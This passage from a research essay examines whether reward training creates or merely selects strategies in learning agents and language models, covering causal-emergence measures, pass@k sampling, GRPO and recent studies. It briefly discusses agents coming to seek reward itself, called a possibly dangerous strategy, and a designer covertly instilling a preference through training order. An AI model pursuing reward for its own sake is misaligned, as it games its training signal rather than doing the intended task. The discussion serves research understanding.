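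The post acknowledges this and proposes tests. Researchers could give a language model a measurable head start in reward-seeking, then train it first on single tasks and then on many. They could check whether the curves have the predicted shape and whether more variety lowers the starting share that reward-seeking needs. Until someone runs these tests, the post's model is a clear hypothesis, with invented numbers, about when variety should matter.

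### Measuring how much the whole predicts

Another approach is to try to measure emergence directly and test whether the measurement predicts how learning will go. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Y is a fair coin flip and X completely determines it, I(X; Y) is 1 bit.

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure in 2013 that compares two descriptions of the same system. Suppose a description has n states and pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j. Start the system in each state equally often, and let p̄ⱼ be the resulting probability of ending in j. The effective information is

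EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

Causal emergence is then EI for the coarse description minus EI for the fine one, if the result is positive. For example, suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. The fine description has an EI of 0.81 bits. If the first three states are grouped into one, the coarse description has two states that each lead only to themselves, for an EI of 1 bit. Causal emergence is therefore 0.19 bits, because the coarse description leaves out the random movement among the first three states.

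Fernando Rosas and colleagues took a different route in 2020. They ask whether some feature V of the whole predicts its own future better than the parts X¹, X² and so on can:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σⱼ I(Xʲ_t; V_t+1)

A positive Ψ is enough for causal emergence in their sense. For example, two network units might each flip between 0 and 1 at random, except that they always keep matching if they match now and keep differing if they differ now. Their joint state determines whether they will match at the next step, but neither unit's state alone helps predict it, so Ψ is 1 bit. A Ψ of zero or less is inconclusive, because the calculation subtracts information more than once when several parts share it. Ψ needs only observations of a system, so despite the name "causal emergence", it detects prediction. Hoel's version involves setting the system's state, which is closer to what most people mean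 by a cause.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) applied a measure of causal emergence from the Rosas line of work to learning agents. Beyond what the parts predict on their own, the measure adds up how much the whole predicts about the parts' future and about its own. Pigozzi and Levin trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to a survival game, with two kinds of network, two learning methods per task and ten runs of each combination. At intervals they measured causal emergence in a layer of 64 units. To keep the calculation manageable, they divided the units into two groups and used the average of each group as a part.

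They then tried to predict each run's final reward from measurements in the first fifth of training. On all six tasks, causal emergence predicted it better than any one of five standard measures of network activity. Compared with the five combined, it did worse on four tasks, about the same on one and better on one. Adding it to the five improved the prediction on three tasks and did not worsen it on the others. So causal emergence seems to contain useful information, much of which the standard measures also provide.

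The comparison omits the most obvious predictor, how much reward the agent was already earning at that point. Each task also had only 40 runs, spread over four combinations of network and learning method. If one combination tends to score higher, a measure could seem to predict a run's score well when it only reflects which combination produced the run.

Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning. Testing this would require raising or lowering causal emergence during training and checking whether reward changes too. Even then, the result would concern how well the agent performs, not which strategy it learned. A cautious agent and a reckless one could earn the same final reward, and nothing in the study would distinguish them.

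### What a correct prediction would establish

A good prediction supports the claim about modelling only if knowledge of how the agent learns helped to make it. It should therefore be compared with a prediction based only on the task and the training data. Brown and Young took a step towards this by testing a predictor that wasn't given the training order, and it did nearly as well as the one that was. Cases like the tie between two equally good actions would be a harder test, because the task doesn't determine which action the agent will come to prefer, and the result depends on the update rule. Researchers would need many seeds for each agent, since the prediction would be a set of probabilities.

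A formula that passed such a test would count against calling the strategy it predicts weakly emergent. Vastola and Rajan's two stages of pursuit already meet this standard in their small model, but the projection rule for the maze agents is right only on average and was fitted to past data.

All these methods also start from a list of known strategies. Barfuss names safe and risky actions, Brown and Young name colours and shapes, and *Physics of RL* names reward-seeking. The equations then predict which of these strategies should grow. None of these methods would have identified riding a box across the hide-and-seek arena as a possible strategy. Predicting which known strategy will win is still very useful, particularly if one of the candidates is dangerous, but it is a smaller achievement than predicting what an agent will invent.

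If strategies could be reliably predicted from the updates, it would be harder to claim in future cases that they emerged rather than being designed in. Suppose a designer wants an agent that prefers red crosses to red rings, even though its last training stage will reward only rings. According to the projection rule, training the agent on red crosses first should produce that preference. The designer would then have chosen the strategy without writing it down or rewarding a choice between the two objects.

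## Whether training creates or selects strategies in language models

The maze agents that chase crosses and rings start with random weights, so they learn all their preferences in training. A language model starts reward training with many habits learned from human text, whose writers often check their work, abandon bad approaches and split tasks into parts. If a model does these things after reward training, the training may have created the strategies, or it may only have selected existing habits and made them more frequent.

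### Counting tries

To tell the two apart, researchers usually give the base model, as they call the model before reward training, many tries at the same problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaged over a set of problems, this is called pass@k.

| Success per try (p) | 1 try | 64 tries | 1,000 tries |
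|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

A base model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try will seem unable to solve it in an ordinary test, but will probably succeed within a thousand tries. If it succeeds with the same strategy that the trained model uses every time, training selected that strategy. Pass@k only measures whether answers are correct, so someone has to read the solutions to check whether the strategy is the same.

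### More checking, with no reward for checking

The best-known candidate for a new strategy comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company trained by reward alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Half the reward was for a correct final answer, and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, the model's average success rate on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

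Its answers also grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as common. If this is a count per answer, some of the rise reflects longer answers. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

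DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, which it says caused a jump in both accuracy and length. The designers may therefore have caused part of the increase in "wait" by allowing longer answers. Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't count a sudden jump as emergence in any case.

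The training method, GRPO, shows how checking can spread without being rewarded. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets the score

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If we ignore the format reward, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. When only one of the 16 answers is correct, it scores 3.87 and each of the others scores −0.26. The update then makes every word of the correct answer more likely in its context, including any "wait" that came before a correction. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

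### Second thoughts before any reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. Some of its answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem", and answers from nearly all the other base models they examined showed similar reflection. R1-Zero's answers showed reflection more often, but those that did weren't necessarily more accurate. The reflection in the base model's answers is strong evidence that training amplified this habit rather than created it.

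Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO favours long wrong answers over short ones. It divides an answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length, so each word in a wrong answer of 10,000 words receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000 words. An observer could mistake some of the resulting extra length for deeper thought.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) added habits to a model that lacked them, to test whether the habits found in a base model matter. Their task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out about equally bad at it. After the same 250 steps of reward training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and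 Llama about 30%.

Before reward training, Qwen already showed four habits more often than Llama: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama matched Qwen after reward training if it had first been trained to imitate examples of these habits. The examples worked just as well when all their solutions were wrong. With examples that contained empty reasoning or filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35% accuracy, so extra length alone wasn't enough.

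In the version with all four habits, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This is a clear case of selection, because the researchers had supplied all four habits through the training data and reward training favored the two that helped, without anyone specifying which to keep.

### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the repeated-sampling test to models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128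 tries.

Training can raise a model's average success on a single try while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of tries and another on 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0. Average success on a single try rises from 3% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from 96% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, average success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

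A base model with enough tries might just be guessing the right number, so the team read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. It had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and, leaving out one unclear case, to five of six problems from AIME 2024. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the result. Small models that learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning went beyond their base models, which suggests that the limit came from this kind of reward training, not the size of the network.

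### Putting old skills together

Other researchers think such tests miss new skills because the base models are already fairly good at the problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, that change a string of letters. Reward training then taught it to work out combinations of two functions it had never seen together. It could also handle combinations of more than two, which hadn't appeared in the reward training. Imitation training on the same data had neither effect.

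A blog post about an earlier version of the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that rewarding the model only for single functions didn't teach it to combine them, but adding a few two-function problems did. Given many tries, the model without this training caught up on single functions and partly on pairs, but the trained model stayed well ahead on problems with three or more functions.

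A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets each function right 90% of the time but carries a result over to the next function correctly only 10% of the time. It then solves about 8% of two-function problems (0.9² × 0.1) and 0.006% of five-function problems (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴). It solves the two-function problems often enough for reward training to work. If training on them raises the success rate of the carrying step to 95%, the model solves 48% of five-function problems, although it never practised them. Training has only selected a step that the model could already perform one time in ten, yet it has produced long solutions that previously appeared about once in 17,000 tries.

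Later results conflict. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training on chains of three to five problems didn't improve a model that had learned only the separate skills, but it gave large improvements when the model had first imitated some two-part examples. Yuan and colleagues may have got a different result because their training included pairs, where accidental successes are much more common than in longer chains. Ma and Anand's results in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. They tested four models with up to 32 billion weights on small programs that transform grids. Imitating a handful of examples taught the models to combine operations, provided the examples couldn't be solved by a shortcut. Reward training preserved that ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

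Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue that reward training does build new skills, but only from parts that the model has already mastered. They asked Qwen-2.5-1.5B questions about invented people. Each question needed one fact from memory and another from a passage, such as the job of a new editor's business partner. These are the scores after imitation training and before any reward:

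| What the model imitated | Familiar types of question | Questions with a relation absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90% | 18% |
| Memory and passage questions separately | 35% | 24% |

Reward training then improved the second model greatly and the first hardly at all. This result is useful to developers, who might otherwise pay for many combined examples. But "synthesizes", the paper's word for what reward training does, is too strong. Before this training, the second model already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly, so the updates had many successes to select from.

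Even training on the component skills has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

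### Shortcuts nobody taught

The best evidence that training creates strategies comes from a small artificial language, where researchers know everything the model saw beforehand. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses invented rules for rewriting strings of symbols, such as one that lets "dff" shrink to "b". A network first learned from long chains of random single moves, some shrinking the string and others expanding it. It then received a reward of 1 for writing a well-formed chain that shrank a given string to the correct symbol.

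The model had room for only 256 tokens (symbols or groups of symbols), and many problems were too long to solve one move at a time within that limit, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" can shrink straight to "a". The moves in its earlier training included no such shortcuts.

Before reward training, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reward training, it solved such problems within 16 tries. Shortcuts began to spread around step 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary moves by about step 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its shortcuts at earlier checkpoints.

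These shortcuts work much like options, but the designers didn't specify any of them or supply a higher level to choose among them. Unlike the option-critic's options, the shortcuts lasted, because the designers' length limit made multi-step moves worth having.

Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO because, although the model also tried many shortcuts, most of them broke the rules. Suppose an invalid rewrite appears in two of four successful answers and nine of twelve failed ones. Imitation trains the model to copy the rewrite along with the rest of those two successful answers, while GRPO makes it less likely because it is more common among the failures.

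Earlier training also mattered, because shortcuts spread only if the model had often seen several shrinking moves in a row. They did not spread when it had seen as many shrinking moves overall but fewer in a row. This refines Gandhi and colleagues' finding about starting habits, since the model needed practice at short sequences as well as at the separate moves.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They tested it on 40 problems at each of four levels, all too long to solve step by step. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 tries, while the model before reward training rarely solved any in 1,024. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. One kind of shortcut had been neither demonstrated nor needed in training, but the model applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.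 This shortcut was similar to those the model had learned, so using it was a modest step beyond them, but the result rules out the idea that the model had only memorised particular strings.

### Longer training and agents with tools

Longer training might also take a model further from its base. NVIDIA's *ProRL* claims that prolonged training finds strategies that base models don't reach even with extensive sampling. For a second version, described in *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 3,000 steps on five kinds of task. The model's results improved both with one try and with many, which contradicts any general rule that training narrows what a model can solve. But NVIDIA also changed the training method in several ways, for example by periodically resetting the reference model that limits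 how far training can drift, so the extra steps may not explain all of the improvement.

Agents that use tools have more room for new strategies, because they can act on what they find. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 tries at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. On a single try, the starting model did slightly better, solving 36% against the trained agent's 34%.

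Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence for this is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model did not and failed one that the starting model solved. Six coin flips would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. Also, if the starting model had a 1% chance of answering a question on each try, it would still fail all 64 tries about half the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the change as a reweighting of strategies that the model already had. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. The reward-trained agent solved nine two-search questions that an agent trained on expert examples did not, and the reverse was true of only one.

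For longer tasks, *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs of an agent before and after reward training. The trained agent more often recovered from failed commands and reread its own work to check it. It also replaced many general-purpose commands with specialised tools. Error recovery remained its weakest ability, and the researchers suspect that it may need special data or training methods. These comparisons show which habits became more common, but not whether training created or selected them.

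The 2025 findings that have held up best are that a model's starting habits are important and that it can't learn from questions it never gets right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the questions that most need new reasoning provide no learning signal. The result of Yue and colleagues still holds for the models and tests they used, but the newer experiments make it hard to defend as a general limit on reward training. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights. The test requires both the base model and the trained one, so outsiders can't apply it to a leading model unless the developer gives them access to both.

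### When success is too rare to measure

A base model that fails a thousand times at a problem may have no chance of solving it, or only a small one. With a 0.1% chance of success per try, it would still fail 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time. Pooling tries across problems can give a tighter limit. The artificial-language model failed in all 32,768 tries at its 32 hardest problems, so its average chance of success per try there was probably below about one in 11,000. Showing in the same way that the chance is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion failures.

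No number of failed tries can show that p is exactly zero, and it almost never is. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so any solution of finite length could appear eventually. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of tries, even words drawn at random would produce a correct solution. So "the base model can't do this" always means that it can't within some number of tries, which researchers have to choose.

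Calculating p instead would require adding up the base model's probabilities for every wording that carries out the strategy, and nobody can list them all. The base model does assign a probability to each word of any one solution. Yue and colleagues averaged these probabilities for the trained model's answers to two AIME problems and found that the average was quite high. But a whole answer can still be very unlikely. If each word has a probability of 91%, a particular answer of 1,000 words has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹. That figure isn't p, because it leaves out all the other wordings of the same strategy.

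Even an exact value of p wouldn't show whether training created the strategy. In the string-function example, a five-function solution was almost absent at the start, but each of its steps was fairly common. The grid agent of Kobayashi and colleagues succeeded only about once in a million tries, although its network already contained the subgoals it needed. Researchers can learn more by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking whether each part of a strategy was common enough to earn reward before the next part appeared. A program can identify the first use of every shortcut in the artificial language, but in ordinary prose someone first has to decide which sentences count as the same strategy.
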